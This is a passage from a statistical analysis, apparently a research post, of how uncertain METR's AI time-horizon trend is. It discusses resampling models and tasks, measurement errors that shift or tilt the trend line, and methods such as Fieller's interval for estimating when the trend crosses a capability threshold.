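Resampling models estimates how the trend might have differed under another history of releases. It involves drawing 12 models with replacement from METR's 12 and refitting the line. The refitted line depends heavily on whether the draw includes GPT-2 and GPT-3.

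A model's effect on the slope is proportional to the distance between its release date and the average release date. Only five of the 12 models came out before 2024. The sum of the squared distances from the average date determines how precisely the slope can be estimated, and GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) account for about two-thirds of that sum. Doubling GPT-2's horizon would lower the slope by about 0.10 doublings a year, while doubling o3's would raise it by only 0.04.

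About 11% of resamples contain neither GPT-2 nor GPT-3. In these, the standard error of the slope is typically more than twice as large as in the full data. A resample of 12 models contains fewer than eight different ones on average. For the trend since 2024, which is fitted to seven models, the average is between four and five.

METR had the same difficulty before it had any results for the oldest models. It wrote the 66 very short tasks mainly to measure those models, since GPT-3 fails every longer task. An exchange with a pseudonymous task contributor showed the importance of these early points. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, abstractapplic (2025) refitted the trend using only private HCAST tasks. The line then reached a one-month horizon in mid-2039, about a decade later than with all the tasks.

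Thomas Kwa and Megan Kinniment of METR replied that this choice had also removed the short tasks, and with them every model before GPT-4. Kwa estimated the damage to the error bars in two steps:

- Using 32 tasks instead of 170 widens them by √(170/32), or 2.3 times.
- Starting with GPT-4 cuts the range of release dates to a third, which makes the error in the slope three times as large.

Together, these make the error bars 6.9 times as wide. When Kwa ran the bootstrap on the private HCAST tasks alone, some resamples had a negative slope, so their lines never reached the threshold. Using the 2024–2025 trend, the 80% interval for the date when the horizon reaches one month ran from early 2026 to mid-2047. Kinniment recalled an early version of the chart that used only HCAST tasks and models released within six months of each other. Extending it by 12 months gave a 95% interval of 30 minutes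 to two years for the horizon.

After restoring the short tasks, abstractapplic got a date of mid-2030, only half a year later than with the full suite. The 2039 date resulted mostly from losing the early models and had little to do with whether the tasks were private.

The early models make the slope estimate much more precise, but only if progress from 2019 to 2022 is a good guide to progress now. They can also make the long trend look more robust than it is. When METR introduced its new task suite, it could not easily rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it reused their old horizons. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, although the doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth. That stability is weak evidence that the long trend is robust, because the reused horizons are the trend's most influential points.

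### How much the choice of models matters

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, a summary of the original paper, says the results are not especially sensitive to the choice of models. The estimated doubling times give this some support. The estimate was 212 days in the first version of the paper, 207 in the version that added o3, and 196 on the old task suite with releases up to the end of 2025.

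The straight line also fits the 12 models closely, with an R² of at least 0.96. The usual regression formula turns this into a standard error for the slope:

standard error / slope = √((1 − R²) / (R²(n − 2)))

With an R² of 0.96 and 12 models, the standard error of the slope is 6.5% of its value. The 95% interval is about 14% either way, or roughly 180 to 240 days for the doubling time. METR's interval from resampling tasks and attempts is about 19% either way. If the two errors were independent, the combined interval would be about 24% either way. Combining them this way counts some noise twice, because luck on the tasks partly explains why models depart from the trend line.

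The scatter among models adds a moderate amount to the width of the published interval if each model is a separate piece of evidence. That is doubtful, because every model in the original paper came from OpenAI or Anthropic, and some are closely related. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1 three months apart.

Kwa and colleagues suggest that training models to act as agents may explain the faster growth since 2024. If one new training method raised the horizons of several models, a bootstrap that draws those models separately counts the same advance several times, and its interval is too narrow. Resampling whole developers would keep related models together, but it doesn't work with only two developers. Half of the resamples would contain just one developer, and those with only Anthropic's models would have no data from before 2024.

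### Reapplying the "best so far" rule

Forecasters usually want to know when the best available model will reach a threshold, so they fit the line only to models that had the longest horizon of any model when released. METR counted 17 such models among 33 on the old suite and 11 among 14 on the new one.

Whether a model set a record depends on noisy measurements. On the new suite, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and the November 2023 version has a horizon of 3.6 minutes. A slightly different set of tasks could reverse their order, and the November version would then not have set a record.

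A proper resample therefore has to start from every model that METR tested. It redraws the models, refits their horizons, and then selects the record-setters. If it starts from only the 12 frontier models, no other model can take the place of one that is missing from the draw. But if a developer had not released its record-setting model, a slightly weaker model that the original analysis left out might have set the record.

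The rule also favors lucky scores. Suppose several equally able models are released at about the same time, each with an independent standard error of 0.5 doublings. The highest of two estimates is too high by 0.28 doublings on average, and the highest of five by 0.58. More developers release competitive models now than in 2019, so this bias probably grows over time and makes the fitted trend slightly too steep. The real effect is smaller than in this example because much of the error in METR's horizons comes from the choice of tasks, which affects all the models together.

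### Redrawing tasks and models together

Each model attempts many tasks, and many models attempt each task. Statisticians call such data crossed rather than nested. The data fit in a table with a row for each task and a column for each model.

Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, studied a simple way to resample such a table, which is to draw rows and columns separately, each with replacement, and keep the results where they meet. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) gives an example in which people respond to words. If a person is drawn twice and a word three times, each of that person's responses to that word appears six times. For METR's data, the rows would be task families, and the computer would refit the horizons and the trend after each draw of rows and columns.

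Owen's formulas show what goes wrong with a simpler method. Suppose each of C models has one result on each of R tasks. The variance of the overall average is

σ²(tasks)/R + σ²(models)/C + σ²(rest)/(RC)

The three σ² terms are the variance between tasks, the variance between models, and the variance of what remains in each cell. A naive bootstrap, which draws single cells from the table, divides all three by RC. With 170 tasks, 12 models and three equal variances, its standard error is nearly eight times too small, because it treats 2,040 results as if they came from 2,040 different models. The pigeonhole bootstrap's standard error is only about 3.5% too small. In large tables it slightly overstates the variance, but here drawing only 12 models with replacement has a larger, opposite effect, understating the variance between models by about a twelfth.

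Owen cites a proof by the statistician Peter McCullagh that no bootstrap is exact for crossed data. *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) shows that the pigeonhole method becomes accurate for averages, and for many statistics calculated from them, as both the rows and the columns grow. METR's data has many rows but only a dozen columns, which is a small number to rely on for this result.

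*Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) describes a version of the bootstrap that may suit short lists of models better. It gives each row and column a random weight and multiplies the two to weight each cell. If the weights are always above zero, GPT-2 may count for very little in some rounds, but it is never left out.

The main alternative is a mixed-effects fit, which estimates the variation among tasks and among models directly. For time horizons it could have this form:

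logit of the pass rate = β(level + slope × time + u − log₂ t − v)

Here u is how far a model is above or below the trend line, and v is how much harder a task is than others of the same length. The fit treats the u values and the v values as random draws from two separate bell curves, and estimates the widths of those curves together with the level and slope of the trend. The interval for the slope therefore includes the uncertainty from having sampled particular tasks and particular models.

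Nguyen and Fithian's fit includes the task half of this equation, with a random effect for each family and each task. It fits a separate ability for each model and doesn't use release dates, so it produces no trend. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* replaces METR's separate steps with a single Bayesian fit that can include the trend.

Owen preferred the bootstrap because mixed-effects models are hard to fit to huge, patchy datasets such as 100 million film ratings. METR's table is small enough that this difficulty matters little, so the mixed-effects fit is probably the better choice here. It keeps GPT-2, which the bootstrap leaves out in a third of its rounds, and it can include an extra term for models from the same developer.

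The fit still has to estimate the scatter among models from only 12 of them, so the 95% interval for the width of the u curve runs from about 0.7 to 1.75 times the estimate. A Bayesian fit can include this uncertainty in the interval for the slope, but the result then depends partly on the prior. The fit also needs data from every tested model, including those that never set a record, because a bell curve does not describe models selected for being the best.

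## Errors that shift the trend line and errors that tilt it

METR's 95% interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 spans a factor of twelve, while its interval for the doubling time since 2023 spans only a factor of 1.5. The doubling time can be estimated more precisely because the slope of the trend depends only on how the models' horizons differ from one another. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the line up or down without changing its slope, but an error that affects old and new models differently tilts the line.

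### How shared errors cancel

An unusually hard set of tasks lowers every model's horizon, which is why Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope than in any single horizon. How much of the shared error cancels follows from the variance of a difference. If two estimates have standard errors s₁ and s₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then

variance of the difference = s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂

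Suppose two models came out two years apart, and the line through their log horizons rises 2 doublings a year. Each log horizon has a standard error of 0.7 doublings, so the interval around each model's horizon extends a factor of 2.6 either way. The slope is the difference between the two log horizons divided by two years.

| Correlation between the errors | Standard error of the slope (doublings a year) | 95% interval for the doubling time | Standard error of the average level (doublings) |
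|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 4.0 to 11.9 months | 0.49 |
| 0.4 | 0.38 | 4.3 to 9.7 months | 0.59 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 4.9 to 7.7 months | 0.66 |
| 0.95 | 0.11 | 5.4 to 6.7 months | 0.69 |

If the errors in the two horizons have a correlation of 0.8, the slope is more than twice as precise as it would be with independent errors, even though each horizon is just as uncertain. The average level becomes less certain, because shared errors do not average out.

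An error shifts the trend line without tilting it only if the models at both ends of the line share the error. A model's time horizon depends mostly on its results on tasks of about that length. GPT-2's horizon of 2 seconds comes from METR's very short tasks, and o3's horizon of nearly two hours comes from much longer ones. An unlucky choice of hour-long tasks therefore tilts the line, because it lowers the horizons of o3 and its contemporaries but not GPT-2's.

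Errors that only the newer models share make the slope less certain. In one example, three old models are followed four years later by three new ones, and each model has a standard error of 0.7 doublings. The standard error of the slope is 0.14 doublings a year if all six errors are independent, and 0.06 if they all have a correlation of 0.8. It is 0.23 if the errors have that correlation within each group but none between the groups, because the three new models then move up or down together and tilt the line.

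METR's trend since 2019 may be closer to this last case than Kwa and colleagues' explanation suggests. If the errors in the 12 horizons were independent, and each horizon's interval extended a factor of two either way, the interval for the doubling time would be about 9% either way. METR's bootstrap over tasks and attempts gives 19%. Errors shared among the recent models could explain the difference, as could larger errors in the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3. The cancellation should work better for trends that start in 2023 or 2024, because their models' horizons depend on more of the same tasks.

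### How far each kind of error moves the date

Kwa and colleagues compare the two kinds of error using o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days. The one-month threshold is eight doublings above 39 minutes, so the trend reaches it 4.8 years after o1's release. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the trend would need one more doubling and reach the threshold 0.6 years later. If the doubling time were twice as long, the delay would be 4.8 years, because the error would affect all eight doublings.

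A forecast can therefore stay roughly right even when the level is measured very poorly. On the 207-day trend, overestimating horizons tenfold would make the predicted date only 1.9 years too early.

The eightfold difference depends on the distance to the threshold. Halving the level always delays the predicted date by one doubling time, while doubling the doubling time delays it by the original doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings left. Opus 4.6, with a 12-hour horizon, is only 3.8 doublings from the threshold. At 131 days per doubling, halving the level delays the date by 4.3 months, and doubling the doubling time delays it by 16 months.

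The two errors are also not equally likely. METR's intervals allow for an error of a factor of two in a single horizon, but only about a fifth in the doubling time. In the o1 example, a 19% longer doubling time delays the date by 0.9 years, not much more than the 0.6-year delay from halving the level. In the Opus 4.6 example, a doubling time of 161 days, the top of METR's interval, delays the date by 3.7 months, slightly less than halving the level does. As the threshold gets closer, errors in the level make up a larger share of the total error.

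### Errors that mostly shift the line

METR's success curve depends on the ratio of a model's horizon to a task's length. If everyone METR timed had taken twice as long, every task length and every horizon would double, and the trend line's slope would stay the same.

Real timings are noisy as well as possibly biased. METR modeled each timing as the task's true length multiplied by a random factor. Using tasks that several people completed, it found that the natural logarithm of this factor has a standard deviation of 0.78. The corresponding figure for expert estimates is 1.05, based on tasks that someone estimated before other people completed them. The logarithm of the geometric mean of three timings has a standard deviation of 0.45, so about 80% of such averages are within a factor of 1.8 of the true length.

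ErnestScribbler's robustness check allowed for the small number of timings per task, for failed attempts, and for tasks that no person had completed. It also tested a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people, which moves horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. This is good evidence that errors in human times affect the trend line's level much more than its slope.

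The table shows how much several such errors would change the crossing date, assuming that each error affects all models equally and that the doubling time is 131 days.

| Change | Effect on horizons | Change in the crossing date |
|---|---|---|
| People really take 2.3 times as long as recorded | 2.3 times longer | 5.2 months earlier |
| Failed human attempts count towards task length | 28–47% longer | 1.5 to 2.4 months earlier |
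| An arithmetic mean replaces the geometric mean | up to 36% longer | up to 1.9 months earlier |
| Tasks are one point messier | about 31% shorter | 2.3 months later |

METR leaves out failed attempts, which makes tasks look shorter than they are, because someone who gives up after five hours has shown that the task can take longer than that. But METR's payment scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early and move on to a task where they expected to earn more. Some failures are therefore weak evidence of how long a task takes, and a correction of 28–47% may be too large.

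The last row concerns features of real work that benchmarks tend to leave out, such as unclear success criteria or a changing environment. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks for the presence of 16 such features. Each additional point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points, which is equivalent to roughly half a doubling of task length when the success rate is near 50%. However, progress was about equally fast on messier and less messy tasks. On tasks under an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025.

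Within METR's suite, messiness appears to shift the trend line without changing its slope. But no task in the suite scored above 8 points for messiness, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The trend on work that messy could have a different slope.

### Errors that grow with task length

The clearest example of a tilt comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug fixes in open-source software. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons calculated from it doubled around every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on their own tasks. They attribute the difference to the benchmark's annotators underestimating how long the easiest fixes take.

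To check the annotators' estimates, METR had people attempt six of the fixes. Four were in the under-15-minute category, for which METR had estimated a typical time of 3.9 minutes. They took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, and the geometric mean of 33 minutes was about eight times METR's estimate. In the one-to-four-hour category, the recorded times averaged 132 minutes, close to the expected 120.

An error of this kind makes the weaker models look worse than they are and leaves the stronger ones alone.

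| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| o1 | 39 minutes | 51 minutes |
| Growth between them | 2.6 doublings | 5.9 doublings |

Six tasks are too few to measure the bias precisely. But an eightfold error at one end of the scale equals three doublings, which is enough to explain most of the difference between the two benchmarks.

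METR's short tasks may have the opposite problem. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 recordings of people at work and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25–75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If half of an 8-minute task is overhead, it contains only 4 minutes of real work, while an 8-hour task is almost all real work. The two tasks are then seven doublings apart in real work, rather than the six in recorded length, so growth over this range would be a sixth faster than it looks.

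Familiarity with a project has a similar effect. METR timed maintainers and outside contractors on a few issues from one of its own software projects. The contractors took 14 to 19 times as long on three 5-minute fixes, but only about 5.5 times as long on a 20-minute fix, where their solution still needed changes. Part of the extra time probably went to learning the code, which adds a fixed amount of time and so matters less on longer tasks. Measuring horizons in maintainers' time would therefore shorten them all and might also steepen the trend, although four issues are only weak evidence for this.

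ErnestScribbler suggested that stronger people may have worked on the harder tasks, which would also tilt the trend line, but could not test this without more data from METR. It is plausible because Kwa and colleagues tried to match people to suitable tasks. If so, the long tasks would take an ordinary professional longer than METR recorded, and the estimated horizons of the newest models would be too short.

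For example, suppose the people timed on one-minute tasks were typical professionals, those timed on 16-hour tasks were twice as fast as typical, and the difference grew steadily in between. The recorded lengths span 9.9 doublings, but a typical professional's times would span 10.9. The true slope would then be 10% steeper than the fitted one, and a doubling time of 131 days would become 119. If the shortfall in recorded length grows by k doublings with each doubling of recorded length, the true slope is (1 + k) times the fitted slope. Timing more people would not reveal this error if METR kept assigning them to tasks in the same way.

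Human success rates also fall as tasks get longer, so comparing models with people can tilt the trend line too. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* replaces the fixed 50% success rate with the human success rate at each task length, so a model's horizon is the length at which its success curve crosses the human curve. By this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period.

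A small difference in steepness can produce this large change. If the human curve is r times as steep as the model's, and both slopes stay fixed, each doubling of the model's 50% horizon moves the crossing point by 1/(1 − r) doublings. With an r of 0.72, a 50% horizon that doubles every 6.8 months gives a crossing point that doubles every 1.9 months. As the two curves become parallel, the crossing point moves to infinity.

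The human curve is also doubtful, because it counts the people who gave up early. Kwa and colleagues paid people to spend up to eight hours, but when they calculated a human horizon the same way as for models, they got about 1.5 hours, which they consider artificially low. The 1.9-month doubling time is therefore a poor basis for a forecast.

### Noise that affects only the newest models

Even independent errors in task lengths can tilt the line, because they affect some horizons more than others. These errors make a success curve shallower, because some tasks with long recorded lengths are actually short, and models pass them. As with METR's regularization mistake, the shallower curve barely changes the horizon of a model in the middle of the suite's range but lengthens the horizon of a model near the long end. The longest recorded lengths are also more likely to be overestimates than underestimates,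 because overestimating a task's length makes it more likely to rank among the longest.

METR estimated the size of this effect by simulation-extrapolation, often called SIMEX. The true task lengths are unknown, so nobody can remove the noise directly. But a computer can add more noise, measure how the horizon responds, and extend that relationship backwards:

1. Start from the estimated noise in each task's length. In natural logarithms, its standard deviation is 0.78/√n for a task with n successful timings and 1.05 for an expert estimate. METR assumes no noise for the very short tasks.
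2. Multiply each task's length by a random factor whose variance is λ times the variance of the existing noise. A λ of 1 adds as much noise as the data already contain. Create 200 datasets for each value of λ.
3. Refit the model's success curve to every dataset, and divide each new horizon by the original one.
4. Fit the curve e^(cλ) to these ratios, where c measures how quickly the horizon grows as noise increases.
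5. Set λ to −1, which represents removing the existing noise. The corrected horizon is the original multiplied by e^(−c).

The correction lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%, from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, though METR says the true reduction could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. The 36% reduction implies a c of about 0.45, so doubling the variance of the noise would lengthen the horizon by about 57% on average. With that much added noise, the middle 95% of simulations ranged from no change to an increase of 150%.

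Most of the correction comes from the steepness of Opus 4.6's own curve. When METR gave all models the same steepness, the correction was only 6%. Three versions of the logistic curve and a Weibull curve gave horizons of about 8 to 12 hours before the correction and 6.8 to 7.9 hours after it. This agreement makes a figure near 7 or 8 hours more credible than 12, although all four corrections rely on the same estimates of the noise.

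For models before Opus 4.5, the noise had little effect on the 50% horizon, so correcting for it lowers the newest points and tilts the trend. In an invented example, five models come out at six-month intervals, and the trend rises 2.8 doublings a year, reaching 12 hours when the newest is released. Lowering only the newest model's horizon by 36% lengthens the doubling time from 131 to 144 days and delays the date when the trend reaches a one-month horizon by 3.5 months. Lowering all five horizons by 36% would delay that date by 2.8 months. For a threshold eight doublings away, the delay would be 5.3 months if only the newest horizon were lowered and still 2.8 months if all five were.

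Noise affects the 80% horizon differently. It makes the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 80% at a shorter task length, so the horizon falls for models generally. Correcting for the noise mostly shifts the 80% trend upwards. METR notes that the 80% horizon is also not a fully independent estimate, because it comes from the same two-parameter curve, and that better results on very hard tasks can lower it.

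Several other corrections also mainly affect the newest models. Capping all task lengths at eight hours shortens recent models' horizons by 10–15% and changes older ones less. The corrections for regularization and for public tasks, described earlier, also lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 much more than those of most older models. These reductions overlap, so forecasters can't simply add them together. On private tasks alone, for example, the SIMEX correction for Opus 4.6 is 26% instead of 36%. But they all flatten the trend, so a trend line that ends with Opus 4.6 is probably somewhat too steep, unless the people who did the longest tasks were unusually fast.

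### The flat region between 2 and 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian found the flat region mentioned earlier by estimating a separate difficulty for each of METR's tasks from the results of 26 models. They let average difficulty follow a flexible rising curve, f, where METR's fit has a straight line:

logit of the pass rate = α − β × difficulty, where average difficulty = f(log₂ t)

Here α is the model's ability, t is the task's length and β is the same for all models. The fitted f is close to straight outside the flat region. Overhead that varied from task to task could explain some of the flat region, because it would make recorded time a less accurate measure of difficulty. The fixed overhead in human times does not explain it, because it would make real work rise faster than recorded time.

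A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which f equals α/β. Where f is flat, a small gain in ability lengthens the horizon a lot. Suppose f rises by 0.2 units per doubling of human time between 2 and 30 minutes, and by 1 unit per doubling elsewhere. Raising the horizon from 2 to 30 minutes takes 3.9 doublings, and so a gain of 0.78 units in α/β. The same gain would raise a 2-hour horizon to only 3.4 hours. Equal distances on METR's logarithmic chart can therefore represent different gains in ability.

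The new fit changes the horizons most for six models from the GPT-4 era. METR had estimated their horizons at between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals. The two methods nearly agree on the strongest models. The GPT-4-era models have little effect on the slope of a trend that starts in 2019, because they are close to the average release date. But they are the first points in a trend that starts in 2023, so errors in their horizons tilt the line.

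Nguyen and Fithian also found that their ability estimates, once rescaled, almost exactly matched METR's published horizons, with an R² of 0.996. METR's horizons therefore measure ability on these tasks very well, even where they are less accurate as task lengths. The straight line on METR's chart is good evidence that ability has grown steadily, but weaker evidence that the length of tasks models can complete has grown at the same steady rate.

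The distinction matters for a threshold stated in human time because, as Nguyen and Fithian warn, f, which relates task length to difficulty, could be flat or steep again beyond METR's longest tasks. The gap from 30 to 167 hours is 2.5 doublings, or about 11 months at a 131-day doubling time. If ability kept growing at the same rate, models would cross the gap in just over 5 months if difficulty rose half as fast with task length, and in 21 months if it rose twice as fast.

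## Turning a fitted line into a date, and why the interval is lopsided

In the running example, the trend line is seven doublings below the one-month threshold and rises 2 doublings a year, so it crosses in 3.5 years. The slope has a standard error of 0.25, which gives a symmetric 95% interval of 1.51 to 2.49 doublings a year. Dividing seven by each end gives 4.6 and 2.8 years, so the interval for the crossing date extends 1.1 years after the estimate but only 0.7 years before it.

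The interval is lopsided because the time to the threshold is the remaining distance divided by the slope. Cutting the slope from 2 doublings a year to 1.5 delays the crossing by 1.2 years. Cutting it to 1 adds another 2.3 years, cutting it to 0.5 adds another 7, and at zero the line never reaches the threshold.

### The date is a ratio

The number of years until the crossing is

T = D / b

where D is the distance from today's level to the threshold, in doublings, and b is the slope. Statisticians call this problem inverse prediction or calibration, because laboratories have to solve it whenever they calibrate an instrument. A technician measures samples whose true values are known, fits a line to the readings, and then uses the line backwards to find the value behind a new reading. *A Dynamic Approach to Linear Statistical Calibration* (2014) credits the first solution to Churchill Eisenhart,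 who in 1939 simply inverted the fitted line, as forecasters do now.

Forecasting a date is harder than calibrating an instrument because the capability threshold is beyond all the data, whereas a laboratory normally calibrates one over the range in which it will be used. But the threshold is a fixed number, so it doesn't add measurement noise as a new instrument reading would.

Errors in the distance shift the date symmetrically. If today's level is half a doubling too high or too low, the date moves by three months either way. So in this example, all the lopsidedness comes from the slope. The methods below combine the errors in the level and the slope as if they were uncorrelated, a simplification that makes the interval too narrow, as a later calculation shows.

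### The delta method

The delta method replaces the curve D/b with a straight line that touches it at the estimate. For small errors, the relative variances of the numerator and the denominator then add up:

standard error of T ≈ T √((s_D/D)² + (s_b/b)²)

Here s_D and s_b are the standard errors of the distance and the slope. In the example, the relative errors are 0.5/7 (7%) and 0.25/2 (12.5%), which combine to 14.4%, so the standard error of the date is 0.50 years and the 95% interval is 2.5 to 4.5 years.

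The delta-method interval is symmetric because the method replaces the curve with a straight line, and both ends of the interval are too early. *Ratios* (Franz, 2007), a guide for psychologists and neuroscientists, reports simulations in which the approximation is very good when the denominator's standard error is a small fraction of its value, but fails when the denominator is close to zero. *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (Derumigny, Girard and Guyonvarch, 2019) proposes an index for checking whether a delta-method interval is reliable.

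### Fieller's interval

The statistician Edgar Fieller found a way to avoid the approximation. If T is the true waiting time, the true distance minus T times the true slope is exactly zero. The estimated value, D − bT, differs from zero only because of estimation error, and its variance is s_D² + T²s_b². Fieller's interval contains every T for which D − bT is within 1.96 standard errors of zero:

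(D − bT)² ≤ 1.96² (s_D² + T²s_b²)

Collecting the terms in T gives a quadratic:

(b² − 1.96²s_b²)T² − 2DbT + (D² − 1.96²s_D²) ≤ 0

With the example's numbers, this is 3.76T² − 28T + 48.04 ≤ 0, which holds between 2.7 and 4.8 years.

Testing individual dates shows where the delta method goes wrong. Its interval includes a wait of 2.6 years, but the fitted line, which rises 2 doublings a year, is still 1.8 doublings short of the threshold at that point, with a standard error of 0.82. That is a gap of 2.2 standard errors, so Fieller's interval excludes 2.6 years. A wait of 4.6 years is outside the delta interval, but the line is then only 1.8 standard errors above the threshold, so Fieller's interval includes it. The standard error is larger at 4.6 years because uncertainty in the slope matters more the further the line is extended.

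von Luxburg and Franz (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, restate Fieller's 1954 result and show that it has a simple picture. On a chart with the slope on the horizontal axis and the distance on the vertical axis, the estimate is a point and its uncertainty is an ellipse around that point. Every waiting time corresponds to a straight line through the origin, and longer waits have steeper lines. Fieller's interval consists of the waits whose lines touch the ellipse. If the ellipse reaches the vertical axis, where the slope is zero, those lines include the vertical one, which corresponds to an infinite wait.

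If the level and slope have normally distributed errors with known standard errors, Fieller's interval contains the true date in exactly 95% of repeated studies. A forecaster who must estimate the scatter from a few models should replace 1.96 with a larger value from Student's t-distribution. That value is 2.23 for 12 models and 2.57 for seven, as in METR's 2024–2025 trend. With seven models, the interval in the example widens to run from 2.5 to 5.3 years.

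### Bootstrap dates and Bayesian dates

The bootstrap needs no formula for the date's interval. Each round divides the distance by the slope to get a date, and the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of those dates are the limits. If the resampled levels and slopes follow normal distributions with the example's standard errors, this percentile interval is 2.7 to 4.8 years, the same as Fieller's. The two methods agree because, as long as the slope is positive, a date falls before T exactly when D − bT is negative, so both find their limits from the same probability.

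The bootstrap has an advantage when the errors are not normal, because it carries any lopsidedness in the slopes through to the dates. But Franz warns that bootstrap limits for a ratio can be badly wrong when the slope is close to zero. One remedy, from the statistician J. T. Gene Hwang, is to bootstrap the standardized value of D − bT, find its percentiles, and then solve for the date. Derumigny and colleagues proved that the ordinary percentile bootstrap remains consistent under conditions that allow the denominator to shrink towards zero as the sample grows. That is a large-sample result, so it may not apply to a trend fitted to a dozen frontier models.

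A Bayesian fit gives a probability distribution for the level and slope, and the forecaster calculates a date from each draw from it. With flat priors and normal errors, the middle 95% of dates again runs from 2.7 to 4.8 years. This range has a more direct interpretation: the crossing has a 95% probability of falling within it, given the prior and the straight line.

A prior that is flat for the slope is not flat for the doubling time. Giving every doubling time equal weight instead favors slower trends, which in the example moves the median date from 3.5 to about 3.6 years. The choice of prior matters little here, but it would matter a lot if the data determined the slope less precisely.

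*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis of METR's results, gives a real example of such a distribution. For a straight-line trend, it estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1. That is a slope of 2.79 doublings a year, with an interval that extends 0.45 above the estimate and 0.44 below. The mean date for a one-month horizon is September 2028, with an interval from March 2028 to May 2029. So a nearly symmetric interval for the slope produced a date interval that extends six months before the mean and eight months after it.

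### When the data barely determine the slope

The methods disagree much more when the slope is less certain. In this table, the slope's standard error increases while everything else in the example stays the same.

| Standard error of the slope | Chance that the slope is zero or negative | Delta method (years) | Fieller's interval (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | practically none | 2.5 to 4.5 | 2.7 to 4.8 |
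| 0.50 | 0.003% | 1.7 to 5.3 | 2.3 to 6.9 |
| 0.75 | 0.4% | 0.9 to 6.1 | 2.0 to 13.3 |
| 1.10 | 3.5% | −0.3 to 7.3 | 1.7 upwards |

(The chances in the second column treat the normal error around the slope as a probability distribution for it, as a flat prior does.)

Tripling the standard error from 0.25 to 0.75 makes the early end of Fieller's interval only 0.7 years earlier but the late end 8.5 years later. The delta method's interval leaves out nearly all of that delay. In the last row, it also includes crossing dates in the past, although the line is still seven doublings short of the threshold.

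The upper end disappears when the slope's 95% interval reaches zero, which is also when the coefficient of T² in the quadratic becomes zero. With a slope of 2, this happens at a standard error of 2/1.96, or about 1.02. With seven models and the t-distribution, the limit falls to 0.78, so the third row's standard error of 0.75 would be close to it.

In the last row, Fieller's method also allows crossing dates more than 45 years ago. These dates come from downward-sloping lines, which started above the threshold and fell below it. A forecaster can ignore them as forecasts, but they show that the fit does not establish that the trend is rising.

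An interval with no upper end means that, at this level of confidence, the scores are compatible with a flat line. The threshold may still be reached, and the data still contain information, since the interval in the last row excludes a crossing in the next year and a half. A forecaster can get a finite upper end by choosing a lower confidence level, but that end moves quickly as the level changes. The same data give an 80% interval of 2.0 to 11.9 years and a 90% interval of 1.8 to 36.7 years.

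Statisticians disagree about how useful unbounded intervals are. *A Statistical Perspective on Inverse and Inverse Regression Problems* (2017) describes a calibration method from Bruce Hoadley that can return an interval from minus infinity to infinity, and dismisses that interval as useless. Franz considers unbounded intervals unavoidable when estimating a ratio. Gleser and Hwang proved in 1987 that any method that always gives finite limits for a ratio can fall arbitrarily far short of its stated confidence level, unless denominators close to zero are ruled out. Franz has the better argument for forecasting, since a finite date range would hide that the data have not established a trend.

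The theorem also applies to selective reporting. Suppose forecasters publish a date only when its interval is finite and otherwise wait for more data. Fieller's 95% guarantee applies to the full set of intervals, including the unbounded ones, which rule out only some dates or none. Among the finite intervals, the share that contain the true date can be much lower than 95%. Trends that by chance look steep, with little scatter, are more likely to produce a finite interval, so the published dates would tend to be too early.

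### Why errors in the level and slope reinforce each other

The calculations so far treated the errors in the level and slope as uncorrelated, but both estimates come from the same fitted line. Hannig et al. (2003) note that when a single experiment supplies both parts of a ratio, common sources of error make the two parts statistically dependent.

A least-squares line passes through the average point of the data and pivots around it. The lecture notes *Statistical Inference* (2016) derive the error in a fitted line's height and show that it is smallest at the average of the horizontal values, here the average release date, and grows on either side. Today is later than that date. If the fitted line is too steep, it is therefore also too high today, and the covariance between level and slope is positive:

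covariance of level and slope = m × s_b²

Here m is the number of years from the average release date to today. In textbook examples the covariance is often negative instead, because time zero comes before the data, and a line that is too steep is too low at that point.

A high level means a short distance, so the covariance between the distance and the slope is negative. The variance of D − bT in Fieller's method becomes

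s_D² − 2T × cov(D, b) + T²s_b²

Because the covariance is negative, the middle term adds to the variance and widens the interval. A line that is too steep starts too close to the threshold and approaches it too fast, and both errors make the predicted date too early. A line that is too shallow starts too far from the threshold and approaches it too slowly, which makes the date too late.

If the average release date in the example is 1.5 years ago, the level and slope have a covariance of 0.094 and a correlation of 0.75. The delta method then gives an interval of 2.2 to 4.8 years, and Fieller's method gives 2.5 to 5.2 years instead of 2.7 to 4.8.

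Measuring from the average release date gives the same interval without a covariance term. At that date, the line was 10 doublings below the threshold, so the estimated crossing is five years later. The line's height there has a standard error of only 0.33 doublings. Fieller's interval is 4.0 to 6.7 years from the average release date, which is again 2.5 to 5.2 years from today. This version shows that the slope error acts over all five years, rather than only the 3.5 years from today.

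The correlation is weaker when much of the error in the level comes from a source that affects all models equally, such as slow human timings. But errors that lengthen only the newest models' horizons raise the level and the slope together.

### The mean date and its long tail

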